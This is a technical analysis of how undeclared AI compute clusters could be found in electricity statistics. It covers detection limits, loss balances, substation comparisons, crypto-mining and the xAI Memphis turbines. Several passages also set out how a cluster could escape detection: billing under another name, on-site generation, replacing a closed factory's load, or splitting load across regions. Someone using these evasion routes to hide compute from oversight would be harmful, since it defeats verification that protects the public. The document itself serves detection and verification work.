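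Correcting for weather would lower the detection limits. In January 2026, US household sales were 7.2 TWh lower than a year earlier, equivalent to a constant load of nearly 10 GW. In China, household consumption rose by 23.9%, equivalent to about 30 GW, in October 2025, during unusual heat in the east and centre. It then fell by 6.4% in October 2026.

If an analyst could explain enough of this variation to reduce the remaining variation to 1%, the limits would fall to about 43 GW for China, 17 GW for the United States, 570 MW for Virginia and 120 MW for North Dakota. Monthly data help correct for weather, but twelve monthly readings, like hourly ones, are not independent tests of a slow change.

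The American 1.7% may be too low for China, whose economy changes faster. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expected consumption to grow by 5% to 6% that year. The council already had half a year of data, but growth over the first ten months was only 3.7%. Consumption would have to grow by about 11% in November and December to reach even the bottom of the forecast range. The shortfall so far is equivalent to about 15 GW.

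Xinhua also reports that electricity consumption by energy-intensive manufacturers fell year over year for three months in a row. Such a drop could hide a new cluster's load, just as the French energy savings could have.

A new load can also be hard to find in a small place, because one new mine or closed factory can move the total by several percent. North Dakota's industrial electricity sales nearly doubled between 2015 and 2025, rising by 6.7 TWh, according to Journyx. An analyst who left that growth out of the baseline would mistake it for a hidden load of 760 MW.

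### Where computing showed up

North Dakota is also the clearest case of computing appearing in published statistics. EIA reported in June 2024 that the state's commercial electricity sales had risen by 2.6 TWh, or 37%, since 2019, the fastest growth of any state. It attributed the increase to large computing facilities. Spread over a year, 2.6 TWh equals a constant load of about 300 MW.

The figures imply that North Dakota's commercial customers used only about 7 TWh in 2019, compared with 6.3 TWh in 2015. If that trend had continued, sales would have risen by about another 0.7 TWh by 2023, which leaves roughly 1.9 TWh, or 215 MW, unexplained. The exact size is uncertain because these figures are preliminary, and given how much EIA later revised the national total, they could change. But commercial sales kept growing and reached 11.5 TWh in 2025, so a revision is unlikely to account for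 the whole increase.

The same 2.6 TWh would have been far less obvious in the state's total sales, because industrial sales were growing by an average of 0.67 TWh a year, which adds up to about the same amount over four years. Separate figures for each sector made it possible to tell the two increases apart. If North Dakota's commercial sales varied by 1.7% around their trend, the detection limit would now be about 80 MW, low enough to find a 100 MW cluster. If they varied by 3%, the limit would be about 140 MW, and the cluster would usually go undetected.

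Virginia's increase is much larger. Commercial sales there rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to EIA, equivalent to a constant load of 3.4 GW. From 2015 to 2019 they had risen by only about 1.3 TWh a year, judging from the longer period that Journyx covers. Had they kept to that pace, they would have grown by about 8 TWh over the next six years. The remaining 22 TWh is equivalent to 2.5 GW. (Some of the earlier growth probably came from data centers too.)

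Virginia's industrial sales fell by 4.0 TWh over the decade, enough to cancel out a constant load of about 460 MW in a combined total. Sector detail made the growth easier to see in both states because it separated out this decline in Virginia and growth that had another cause in North Dakota.

The data center industry's growth is unmistakable in Virginia's statistics, but no single site stands out. In a 2024 article, EIA counted 94 data centers connected since 2019, a period in which commercial electricity sales rose by 14 TWh. If the new sites accounted for all of that growth, they averaged 17 MW each, or about 0.1% of the state's electricity, which is too little for one more site of that size to be noticeable.

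The data centers in both states were public, and EIA knew from other information how many there were and why they had come, so it did not have to infer the cause from the sales alone. Without that knowledge, growth of a similar size can have many explanations. New Mexico's industrial sales rose by 7.5 TWh between 2015 and 2025, almost as much as a 1 GW cluster uses in a year. In the first four months of 2026, commercial sales rose by 17.9% in Nebraska, 17.8% in Ohio and 14.4% in Rhode Island. Journyx warns that weather, the schedules of large sites and the timing of new loads can affect four months of data. An analyst could reasonably use a list of such increases to decide where to ask for substation readings.

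Utility-level data can reduce the base further. EIA does not blur its annual aggregates to protect companies that dominate them, and it warns respondents that a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate what they reported. The respondent here is the utility, not its customer, but if a cluster buys from a small utility, that utility's sales may double while the state's rise by 1%.

### Why cryptocurrency mining was hard to measure

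Cryptocurrency mining is a useful comparison because it also fills buildings with computers that run day and night. Miners race to solve mathematical puzzles to create new bitcoins, and electricity is their main running cost. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimates that miners used between 25 and 91 TWh in the United States in 2023, or 0.6% to 2.3% of national consumption. That equals a constant load of 2.9 to 10.4 GW.

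EIA used national electricity statistics only for the denominator of those percentages. For the numerator, it started from an index by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates the Bitcoin network's power use from its computing rate and the hardware that miners could profitably run. The index put global consumption in 2023 between 67 and 240 TWh, with a best estimate of 120 TWh. EIA multiplied the range by 38%, the American share of mining in January 2022, which was the latest month Cambridge had published. If the share had changed in the two years since, the American estimate would be wrong by the same proportion.

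EIA then made a second estimate by listing sites. It found 137 facilities by searching trade publications, company accounts, news reports and miners' replies to members of Congress. For 101 of them, it also found the maximum power, which totaled 10,275 MW. At 80% of that maximum, they would use about 70 TWh a year. This is near the top of the first estimate's range, and it leaves out the other 36 facilities and any that EIA did not find. The 80% came from a few facilities, and EIA said it lacked the data for a well-supported figure.

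The two methods agree closely enough to establish that mining was a load of several gigawatts, but not closely enough to find one more site. The first range is 66 TWh wide, as much as seven or eight 1 GW clusters would use in a year, even though the industry mostly operated in the open. An AI cluster would be harder to estimate by the first method, because it isn't part of a public network whose total computing rate anyone can look up.

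EIA did find mining in one set of records. Generation rose sharply from 2021 at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where press and company reports had placed miners, and the share of output used on site also rose. The plants had produced little before, so the change stood out, as the change at the smelter in New Zealand did at its own meter.

North Dakota's statistics contain a similarly small number. The state's power producers used only 0.18 TWh directly in 2024, an average of 21 MW, which is counted separately from retail sales. A 100 MW cluster that drew its power inside a plant would raise that figure to almost six times its size if the owner reported the consumption.

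To get better national figures, EIA planned a mandatory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners from February to July 2024. A lawsuit by several mining companies halted it, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*, and EIA discontinued the emergency survey. A statistical agency may therefore have to estimate an industry's electricity use even when it has the legal power to require answers and can name the industry's biggest sites.

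China is a harder case. It cracked down on mining in 2021, and much of the industry moved to the United States. EIA noted reports that some mining continued in China but did not estimate how much. The national electricity total could not have settled the question, because even if all the world's Bitcoin miners had moved to China, the change would not have been reliably detectable in its annual consumption. Cambridge's highest estimate of global Bitcoin mining consumption in 2023, 240 TWh, is equivalent to 27 GW, which is below the detection limit for China even with variation of only 1%.

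### What sector figures for data centers add

A total for data centers alone would be a much better baseline than a national total, but such totals are uncertain. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) lists published estimates of data centers' global consumption in 2020 that range from 196 to 1,200 TWh. The difference is equivalent to a constant load of about 115 GW. The top of the range now looks implausible, since Gartner (2026) forecasts only 565 TWh for 2026, after several years of rapid growth. Even so, an estimate that could be wrong by hundreds of terawatt-hours can't reveal an undeclared load of one gigawatt.

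Wang and colleagues explain why the estimates differ so much. One approach counts servers and multiplies by assumed values for power, utilization and cooling. Utilization ranges from under 10% to nearly 100%, and the ratio of facility power to IT power from about 1.1 to more than 2.0, so modest differences in several assumptions multiply into a large difference in the estimate. The other approach starts from metered totals, which avoids those assumptions but cannot separate a data center from the offices that share its meter. Official statistics also often place data centers in a broad commercial or telecommunications category.

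The United States still relies on estimates of data center electricity use. Journyx cites EIA's figure that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, or about 105 TWh, and an estimate that data centers used 4.4% of all US electricity in 2023, or about 170 TWh. The first figure leaves out cooling and other equipment. Multiplying it by 1.4, the higher of Epoch AI's ratios, gives about 146 TWh, which is still below the 2023 estimate, though data centers should have used more in 2025. Storage and network equipment may account for some of the difference. EIA also has to divide servers between stand-alone data centers and rooms in other buildings in its projections, as in *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026).

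Estimates of China's data center consumption have been just as inconsistent. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) lists 200 TWh for 2020, from a state newspaper report republished by the government, and 77 TWh for 2022, from more recent government figures. Consumption can hardly have fallen by more than half during a building boom, so the two figures must use different definitions of data centers or different assumptions. For 2024, Yuan cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 100 TWh, while Caixin gives 140 TWh.

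The National Energy Administration's monthly series is therefore a considerable improvement. Internet data services used 9.9 TWh in October 2026, 34.7% more than a year earlier, and 89.2 TWh in the first ten months, up 40.8%. The ten-month figure equals an average load of 12.2 GW, 3.5 GW more than in the same months of 2025.

A 1 GW cluster would use 0.74 TWh in a 31-day month. That is less than 0.1% of China's electricity consumption in October, but 7.5% of what internet data services used. It would have raised the growth in that category's consumption that month from 34.7% to about 45%. A 100 MW cluster would add 0.07 TWh, which is less than the smallest step in the published figure.

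To notice the larger cluster, an analyst would still need a good forecast for an industry growing by about 40% a year. The category's growth in October was six percentage points below its ten-month average, a difference equivalent to about 600 MW. If errors in forecasting annual growth had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the detection limit would be about 1.6 GW, and with three points it would be about 940 MW. These limits depend on assumed forecasting errors, but they are dozens of times lower than the limit for China's total consumption.

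The category does not contain every data center. Its growth rate implies consumption of about 63 TWh for the first ten months of 2025, or 76 TWh over a full year at that pace. Government figures that Yuan cites put data centers' consumption in 2025 at 150 to 200 TWh. Either those figures are too high or about half of the electricity, or more, goes to data centers that utilities classify elsewhere, such as those inside banks, universities and telephone companies. The difference averages at least 8 GW, which is large enough to include a cluster of any size, whether someone deliberately had it classified that way or a utility recorded its owner's main business.

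Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how China approves data centers. Several agencies share responsibility, and grid companies often get involved only when a site needs a connection. They rely on the customer's declared power demand and don't get details of its racks or cooling. Wang and colleagues want each site's registration to include a technical description and a direct link to its meter readings. The European Union has required data centers of 500 kW and above to report their energy use since 2024, but the reports don't link to meters, so outsiders can't check them against the grid's records.

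Wang and colleagues suggest finding unregistered data centers with software that recognises the shape of their load, and cite studies with accuracies above 85% to 90%. Because data centers are rare, software this accurate could still flag many more other buildings than data centers. Suppose a utility has 100,000 large meters, 100 of them at data centers, and the software is right 90% of the time for both kinds. It would find 90 of the data centers and wrongly flag about 10,000 other buildings. Excluding every customer below 10 MW would greatly shorten the list, but only the utility could do this, because published sector totals don't show individual customers.

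## Using reported losses and energy balances

If a utility supplies a cluster but leaves it out of its sales figures, more electricity will enter the grid than customers appear to buy. An analyst can look for this gap without predicting demand, because hot weather or a busy factory raises both supply and sales. Most of the noise that limits tests on total consumption therefore cancels out.

### The energy balance

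For any area and period:

**Generation + imports − exports − metered sales = technical losses + unaccounted-for energy**

Technical losses are the energy that turns to heat in lines and transformers. Unaccounted-for energy is what remains of total losses after subtracting estimated technical losses, and it includes theft, metering errors and unmetered uses. A published loss rate often combines both as a percentage of supply.

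The generation figure has to exclude the power that plants use themselves. Shanghai's larger plants used 4.58% of their output in 2025, according to the city's economy and informatization commission, 上海市经济信息化委. That is about 5 TWh, nearly as much as the 5.3 TWh the grid lost at its reported rate of 2.55%. An analyst who started from gross output would roughly double the city's apparent losses. The plants' own use needs checking too, as in North Dakota. If a plant reported a 100 MW cluster as its own use, Shanghai's own-use rate would rise to about 5.3%, an increase several times larger than the actual 0.16 percentage points in 2025.

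Whether a hidden load disturbs the balance depends on how the utility records it:

| How the utility records the load | Share in supply | Share in sales | Effect on reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No meter, or a bypassed one | All | None | Rise by all of its use |
| A meter that reads 30% low | All | 70% | Rise by 30% of its use |
| Metered, but left out of published sales | All | None | Rise by all of its use, in published figures only |
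| Metered and billed under another name | All | All | Almost none |
| Metered, but never pays | All | All | None, unless the measure counts unpaid bills |

A cluster will therefore pass this test if its owner pays for its power in the name of a steelworks, or if it runs on generators missing from the supply figures.

An outsider could hardly steal 100 MW without the utility noticing. If someone connected a cluster partway along a high-voltage line that carries 400 MW and normally loses 1%, the meters at the two ends would differ by about 104 MW instead of 4 MW, and metering errors would explain only a few megawatts of the difference. A large unrecorded load would almost certainly need help from the utility, which could just as easily bill it under another name. Even so, the energy balance makes the load harder to hide, because the utility has to record the energy as some other use or as losses,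 or else understate its supply.

### Why technical losses change

The heat produced in a wire is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. At a constant voltage, current is proportional to load, so doubling the load quadruples the heat and doubles the percentage lost. Transformers also use power to magnetise their iron cores, and this loss hardly changes with load.

Losses also depend on when customers use electricity. If a line carries half its average load for half the day and one and a half times its average for the rest, it loses 25% more energy than if it carried the same total at a constant rate. An analyst therefore can't calculate technical losses from annual energy alone.

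Ordinary growth in consumption can look like a small hidden load. Customers in Texas's main grid used more than 488 TWh in 2025, about 5.7% more than in 2024, according to ERCOT (2026). In a province that supplies 150 TWh with 4% losses, a quarter of them fixed, the same growth on unchanged wires would raise the loss rate to about 4.1%, as much as a hidden load of roughly 20 MW would. Upgrades lower the loss rate. Shanghai's consumption grew by 5.3% in 2025, but its loss rate fell by 0.11 points, a drop the commission attributes to better operation and newer equipment.

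Most losses occur near homes and small businesses. A German network company's figures for 2024, EWE NETZ's *Netzverlustdaten gemäß § 10 StromNEV im KJ 2024* (2025), divide them by voltage:

| Part of the network | Energy lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers from high to medium voltage | 40.5 GWh | 0.49% |
| Medium-voltage lines | 50.9 GWh | 0.67% |
| Transformers from medium to low voltage | 68.4 GWh | 1.52% |
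| Low-voltage lines | 93.9 GWh | 1.83% |

Electricity that passes through all four loses about 4.4%. A declared cluster connected at high voltage avoids all four, so it can lower the average loss rate. In the 150 TWh province, a metered 1 GW cluster that added losses of 1% of its own use would reduce the rate from 4% to about 3.8%. That would cancel out the effect of an unrecorded load of about 30 MW.

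The company's losses total 254 GWh, equivalent to a constant load of 29 MW. An unrecorded 100 MW cluster would more than quadruple them, so a load too small to notice in national losses can be detectable in the losses of a single network company.

### How engineers estimate technical losses

Lubbock Power & Light, a city-owned utility in Texas, estimates its losses from meter readings. Its *LPL Distribution Loss Factor and Methodology* (2023) describes a model of the network from the start of each local line to the customers' meters. The model separates losses in the medium-voltage lines from those in the transformers and low-voltage wires. Engineers fit it to readings from substations and customers to get coefficients for calculating the percentage lost at any level of load.

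This method can miss a hidden load because the fit can count unmetered use as technical losses. If a cluster was already drawing power when the engineers collected their readings, some of its use may be included in the coefficients, and later checks will count that part as normal. Estimating losses from the length, thickness and resistance of the wires avoids this problem but requires an accurate map of the network.

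Under its *Section 13* (2023), ERCOT uses the actual load to calculate a loss factor for every settlement interval (the 15-minute period for which the market settles its accounts) and posts the factors the next day. ERCOT's *Data Aggregation* calls the resulting losses "deemed" because they come from coefficients that the utilities submit. ERCOT can audit the coefficients, but any error in them still becomes part of unaccounted-for energy.

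We assume here that estimated losses have a 10% error. Averaged over a year, that is 68 MW (0.6 TWh) in the 150 TWh province and 5.1 GW in a country that supplies 10,000 TWh with 4.5% losses. If these are standard errors, the detection limits for unaccounted-for energy in a single year are about 250 MW and 18.5 GW. Comparing one year with the next gives lower limits, because an error that repeats every year cancels out, but only the single-year test can find a cluster that was already running when the records began.

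### Unaccounted-for energy in Texas and Australia

Grid operators calculate unaccounted-for energy because somebody has to pay for it. ERCOT's *UFE Analysis Reports* describes how this works in Texas. For every settlement interval, ERCOT subtracts total load and losses from the generation supplied to the system. It then divides the difference among its customers' loads, so everyone else would pay for a hidden cluster's electricity. Its annual reports give the total, the percentage of load and any known causes, and they go back to 2002, which is long enough to measure how much the percentage normally varies.

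A hidden 1 GW load would add 1.8 percentage points to ERCOT's figure, and a 100 MW load would add 0.18 points. The test can detect these loads reliably only if the standard deviation of the annual percentage is at most about 0.5 points for the 1 GW load and 0.05 points for the 100 MW load.

This check doesn't cover all of Texas. Some municipal utilities and cooperatives have not joined the competitive retail market, and ERCOT can settle their accounts from meters at the points where they receive power. Those with such meters don't have to submit distribution loss coefficients. If one of them supplied an unmetered cluster, the delivery meter would record the cluster's use as part of the utility's load, and ERCOT's balance would still add up. The gap would appear only if the utility compared the power it bought with the power it sold.

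Australia's figures are more useful for a search because they cover smaller areas. According to *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports*, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has to report total unaccounted-for energy for each local area, identify its sources, set a benchmark and recommend ways to reduce it. Each annual report covers 24 months, and AEMO also publishes the underlying data in four-week blocks.

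On August 21, 2026, AEMO posted figures for weeks 25 to 28 of 2026 and revised figures for weeks 49 to 52 of 2025. An analyst can therefore see a gap about six weeks after a four-week block ends, but may have to wait eight months to learn whether corrected meter readings have closed it. If the four-week figures for an area averaging 2 GW varied by 0.5% of load, the detection limit for one block would be about 36 MW. If a cluster was already running when AEMO set the benchmark, the benchmark could include its load.

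### The same load in a country and in a province

The effect of an unrecorded load on the loss rate depends almost entirely on the size of the system. China is the model for the larger example because in 2025 it became the first country to use more than 10,000 TWh in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026).

A grid that supplies 10,000 TWh a year with a 4.5% loss rate loses 450 TWh. An unrecorded 1 GW cluster adds 8.76 TWh a year to both supply and apparent losses, which raises the loss rate to 458.76 ÷ 10,008.76, or 4.58%. In a province that supplies 150 TWh a year with 4% losses, the same cluster raises losses from 6 to 14.76 TWh and supply to 158.76 TWh, so the loss rate rises to 9.3%.

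The last column gives the largest standard deviation of yearly changes in the loss rate at which the test would still find the load 90% of the time. All the figures are calculated.

| Supply | Unrecorded load | Loss rate before | Loss rate after | Largest yearly variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 TWh | 100 MW | 4.50% | 4.51% | 0.002 points |
| 10,000 TWh | 1 GW | 4.50% | 4.58% | 0.02 points |
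| 150 TWh | 100 MW | 4.00% | 4.56% | 0.15 points |
| 150 TWh | 1 GW | 4.00% | 9.30% | 1.5 points |

A 1 GW load would be noticeable in a province's reported losses unless those losses were very erratic. The 100 MW load adds 0.008 percentage points to the national loss rate, which is less than the smallest step (0.01) in a rate published to two decimal places.

### How much reported loss rates vary

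For a small hidden load, the calculation can be turned into a formula. If S is annual supply, r is the normal loss rate and s is the standard deviation of its yearly changes, both written as fractions, then:

**Detection limit = 3.61 × s × S ÷ (1 − r)**

The result is in terawatt-hours a year, and dividing it by 8.76 gives gigawatts. If the rate has been rising or falling steadily, the analyst should subtract the trend first.

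An analyst can estimate s from a long series such as the World Bank's *Electric power transmission and distribution losses (% of output)*, which covers 1990 to 2023. The series gives losses as a share of generation, so its rates may not match rates calculated as a share of the electricity supplied to the grid.

The next table combines reported figures with assumptions. *Monthly China Energy Update December 2024* (Wang, 2025) gives China's national line loss rate as 4.37% in 2024. *Growth in transmission line length* (Indian Infrastructure, 2023) gives a rate of 16.42% for India's distribution utilities in 2021–22. The US loss rate of 5% and the Indian supply of 1,500 TWh are round figures. The yearly variation is also assumed, except for Shanghai, where it equals the city's change in 2025. The limits are only rough, because a single change is a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

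| Place | Supply | Loss rate | Assumed yearly variation | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,368 TWh | 4.37% | 0.1 points | 4.5 GW |
| United States | 4,270 TWh | 5% | 0.1 points | 1.9 GW |
| India | 1,500 TWh | 16.42% | 1 point | 7.4 GW |
| Shanghai | 209 TWh | 2.55% | 0.11 points | 97 MW |
| Example province | 150 TWh | 4% | 0.1 points | 64 MW |

These limits are about 15 times lower than those for total consumption in China, the United States and Shanghai, but they apply only to a load that is missing from sales. A 1 GW cluster would still go undetected in all three national figures. A 100 MW cluster would be borderline in Shanghai and detectable in the example province.

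The assumption for the United States is probably generous. EIA later revised its figure for 2025 household sales by 4.2 TWh, and without a matching revision to supply, that change alone would move the loss rate by 0.1 percentage points.

India's rate is much less stable. It fell by 5.83 percentage points in a year, from 22.25% in 2020–21, which on a supply of 1,500 TWh equals a constant load of 10 GW. The measure, called aggregate technical and commercial losses, also counts bills that customers do not pay, so it could fall because more customers paid, even if just as much electricity went missing. An analyst should ask for the part that compares energy supplied with energy billed.

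### Changes in accounting that look like hidden load

A change in meter-reading dates alone can cause a false alarm. If the average reading date in the 150 TWh province moves forward by one day, 0.39 TWh of sales shifts into the next period. This adds about 3.2 percentage points to a month's loss rate, or about 0.3 points to a year's, equivalent to a constant load of 45 MW over the year. A monthly balance is therefore of little use unless the sales figures come from meters that record use at least hourly.

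Loss rates in China also depend on where imports are counted. 苏 and 王 (2026) report in *我国建成全域贯通世界级供电服务网络* that 2,123.7 TWh crossed provincial borders in 2025, about a fifth of national consumption. Shanghai counts its 99.8 TWh of imports where they arrive. If the delivery lines lost 3% and the city instead counted imports where they enter those lines, its loss rate would rise from 2.55% to about 4%. A hidden load of about 350 MW would raise the rate by the same amount.

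Even a change in who owns the wires can alter the loss rate. 苏 and 王 also report that in 2025 grid companies took over direct supply to 17,000 housing estates with 7.8 million customers. A grid company that had sold power to an estate through one meter would have counted losses beyond that meter as sales. Once it bills each home, it counts that energy as losses. If each customer uses 2,500 kWh a year and the estates' wires lose 3%, the change adds about 0.6 TWh a year to reported losses, as much as a hidden load of nearly 70 MW running all year.

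### Comparing a transformer with its customers

Utilities look for theft by calculating the balance for much smaller areas. They meter the electricity that passes through a neighbourhood transformer and compare it with the total from the customers' meters. Shanghai has the data to do this often, because all its customers have smart meters that record every 15 minutes and the grid company collects 99.98% of the readings.

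The way a gap changes from day to day helps to explain it. 林, 杨 and colleagues (2024), in *基于台区日线损率曲线特征的线损分析治理*, work for the State Grid company in Shaoxing, in eastern China. They compare each transformer area's daily loss rate with a theoretical value and distinguish four patterns:

| Daily loss rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too high and fluctuating | Theft |
| Too high and steady | A faulty or inaccurate meter at the transformer |
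| Fluctuating, but close to the theoretical value on average | Meters with incorrect clocks |
| Negative | Supply recorded too low |

The rules work less well for computers. A cryptocurrency miner or small cluster that bypassed its meter would draw nearly the same power every day, so the daily loss rate would be high and steady. An engineer following the table would suspect the transformer's meter.

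Readings every 15 minutes can distinguish a constant hidden load from a transformer meter that reads too high. Suppose the other customers use 100 kW at night and 300 kW in the evening, and a hidden load draws a constant 20 kW. Ignoring technical losses, the missing power is 17% of supply at night and 6% in the evening. A transformer meter that read 10% too high would instead make about 9% of supply appear to be missing at both times. An analyst can plot the missing power against the customers' total use. A constant hidden load raises the whole line by the same number of kilowatts, a proportional meter error makes the line steeper, and extra losses in the wires curve it upward.

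Ordinary repairs can hide part of a gap. *基于统计偏差和技术偏差的低压台区线损率分析方法* (黄, 唐 and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in the records from problems in the wires by comparing each kind of deviation with a threshold. In one area, technical improvements reduced the loss rate from 3.1% to 2.5% with the same power supply. The same 0.6-point reduction across the 150 TWh province would cut losses by about 100 MW, enough to hide an unrecorded cluster of that size from anyone who looked only at the total.

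Neighbourhood transformers are too small to supply an AI cluster, but the same comparison works at a substation. If an engineer can estimate technical losses with a standard error of 0.5% of load, the detection limit for unmetered use is 1.8 MW at a 100 MW substation and 9 MW at a 500 MW one. In a search of 1,000 substations, the limits rise to about 2.8 and 14 MW. These limits are less than half those of a baseline test with 1% drift. If someone split 100,000 H100s among twenty unmetered sites drawing 5 to 8.5 MW each, the search would find the sites at 100 MW substations but would probably miss those at 500 MW ones.

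If the utility's map assigns a customer to the wrong substation, that customer's load will also look like missing power. Adding the balances of neighbouring substations removes this error, as it does for transferred load, but a real unmetered load remains in the total.

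## Loads the records miss or misstate

A detection limit applies only to load that the records capture. A cluster with its own generators may add nothing to any of the four records, and one that opens as a factory closes can leave the totals unchanged. A cluster split among several regions can stay below the limit in each. In some countries, the government under suspicion also compiles the figures and could misstate them.

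### Power made on site

Behind-the-meter generation is power made on the customer's site, so it never passes through the utility's meter. If a cluster makes all its own power, its load is missing from substation readings, regional demand and both sides of the energy balance. A 1 GW cluster is then as hard to find in these records as a 10 MW one.

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, counted four such data centers in the United States in June 2026 (*Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*). All had been built in the previous 18 months. Their combined capacity was 2 GW, which Cleanview expected to reach 3 GW by the end of the year. In October, Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, which implies almost 4 GW, already above Cleanview's year-end forecast. Capacity under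 construction had roughly quadrupled.

The announced total of more than 100 GW is a poor guide to what developers will build. One of the best-known projects, Fermi America's Project Matador, had no tenant in June, and satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months. Cleanview estimated that 5 to 13 GW would be operating at the end of 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) say in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid still serves most American data center load, but they expect on-site plants to power well over half of new data centers from 2028. If they are right, grid records will miss a growing share of the sites an analyst wants to find.

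Many sites use both grid power and on-site generation, so their utility meters can give a misleading picture of their size or start date. Colossus 1 in Memphis draws 150 MW from the grid, according to ARI's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*. With 340 MW of IT power, it would need roughly 410 to 480 MW at full load, so the utility's meter would show about a third of it. A Vantage data center in Virginia has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it for years. When it joins the grid, its load will look new even though its computers will have been running for a long time.

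Official surveys omit on-site power plants that are wholly separate from the grid. EIA requires an annual equipment report from plants of 1 MW or more, but only if the generators, or the facility they belong to, can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. The same test applies to EIA's survey of output and fuel, in which gas plants of 200 MW or more also list their fuel purchases by supplier. According to the Federal Register, some plants report where their electricity came from and where it went on a supplementary form. Turbines at a grid-connected site like Colossus 1 therefore fall under the surveys even if they never export power.

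Surveying data centers directly could fill this gap. On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual form for every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would start in 2027. EIA did not specify in the notice whether companies would have to answer, and it would publish only totals. In March, EIA (2026) had started three pilot surveys that cover energy sources as well as consumption, but it confirmed in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that answering them is voluntary.

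### How the turbines at Memphis came to light

xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, announced Colossus 1 in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines there. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), describes what followed, with dates. SELC represents opponents of the turbines in court, so it is not a neutral source, but it published the photographs.

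Residents were the first to notice the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center. In August 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for the site's permits, and the department had none. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines. Photographs taken from a plane that April showed 35, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. SELC then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in operation. Analysts can determine a site's capacity from ordinary photographs, but they need to detect heat or exhaust to tell how much of it is in use.

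The company repeated the pattern on a larger scale for Colossus 2. In July 2025, an affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Noise complaints in November were the first public sign that turbines were running there, and Floodlight later published thermal drone footage in *'A different set of rules'*. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines. By July, regulators' emails showed 59 turbines without permits, about twice the number the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). The state's count of temporary turbines reached 69 that month, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*).

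Even at a site this closely watched, outsiders were uncertain by hundreds of megawatts. A month before regulators counted 69 turbines, Cleanview's satellite images had shown nearly 60 at the Memphis and Southaven sites together, with 1.5 GW of capacity. Some of the difference may be turbines added during that month. The gas burns in Mississippi but the computers are in Tennessee, so an analyst who compared each state's fuel use with its own electricity use would find a mismatch in both.

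Exhaust gave a weaker signal than the photographs. SELC cites a study using NASA data that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, after xAI arrived. ARI cites another satellite analysis that found a 79% rise in peak levels near the site. The two figures measure different things, but a 3% rise in a city full of traffic would hardly have led anyone to an unknown cluster. The rise in peak levels is more useful for confirming a suspected site.

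Fuel is harder to overlook at this scale. Turbines that turn 36% of their fuel's energy into electricity need about 230 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce 1 GW, which generally requires a pipeline. New Mexico has blocked a planned pipeline for the 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, according to Cleanview, and satellite analysis suggests that the project will miss its 2027 target. Air permits can be as large an obstacle. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400 MW plant.

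Most of these traces depend on openness. Residents of Memphis could request records, fly over the site and sue, and a judge has since let a lawsuit over the Southaven turbines go ahead (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). A government hiding its own cluster would not publish the permit and, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, could refuse permission for overflights, but it can't keep satellites away. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite image classifier that recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A satellite search can also look for a large on-site power plant.

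### A new load in place of an old one

If a 300 MW steelworks in the 10 GW example region closes just as a cluster opens, total demand rises only by what the cluster draws above 300 MW. With 1% drift, the three-month detection limit is still 400 MW, but it applies to this net increase, so the cluster would have to draw 700 MW to be detected reliably. A 300 MW cluster would leave the average residual at zero however long the analyst watched.

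Some industrial sites use so much electricity that cutting back could free enough for the largest clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* mentions aluminium smelters in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain that draw 1.2 and 1.6 GW. Smelters run day and night, so overnight demand would not distinguish a cluster from the smelting it replaced. If a 205 MW cluster had opened behind the Tiwai Point smelter's meter during the smelter's cutback in August 2024, even that meter would have shown no lasting change.

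A developer with nothing to hide still has good reason to want a closed factory's grid connection, because American utilities take more than 55 months to process requests for connections of 200 MW or more, according to Epoch AI. An analyst can look for such replacements by comparing electricity use with industrial output, since a smelter that has stopped making metal should not still be drawing power. That comparison fails when a cryptocurrency mine switches to AI, because the mine never had any output that local statisticians could count.

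If the old and new loads are at different substations, an analyst might dismiss the fall at one and the rise at the other as load transferred between them. A network map can rule that out. For example, a steelworks closing 200 km away cannot explain a rise at the cluster's substation.

### A cluster divided among regions

Epoch AI studied whether one company could train a single model with 10 GW of computing spread over many sites. Its hypothetical design places a data center near each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, which have 307 to 779 MW of spare capacity apiece, and connects the sites with a dedicated 4,800 km fibre network. Each site would work on its share of a batch of training data for about five seconds, and then all the sites would combine their results.

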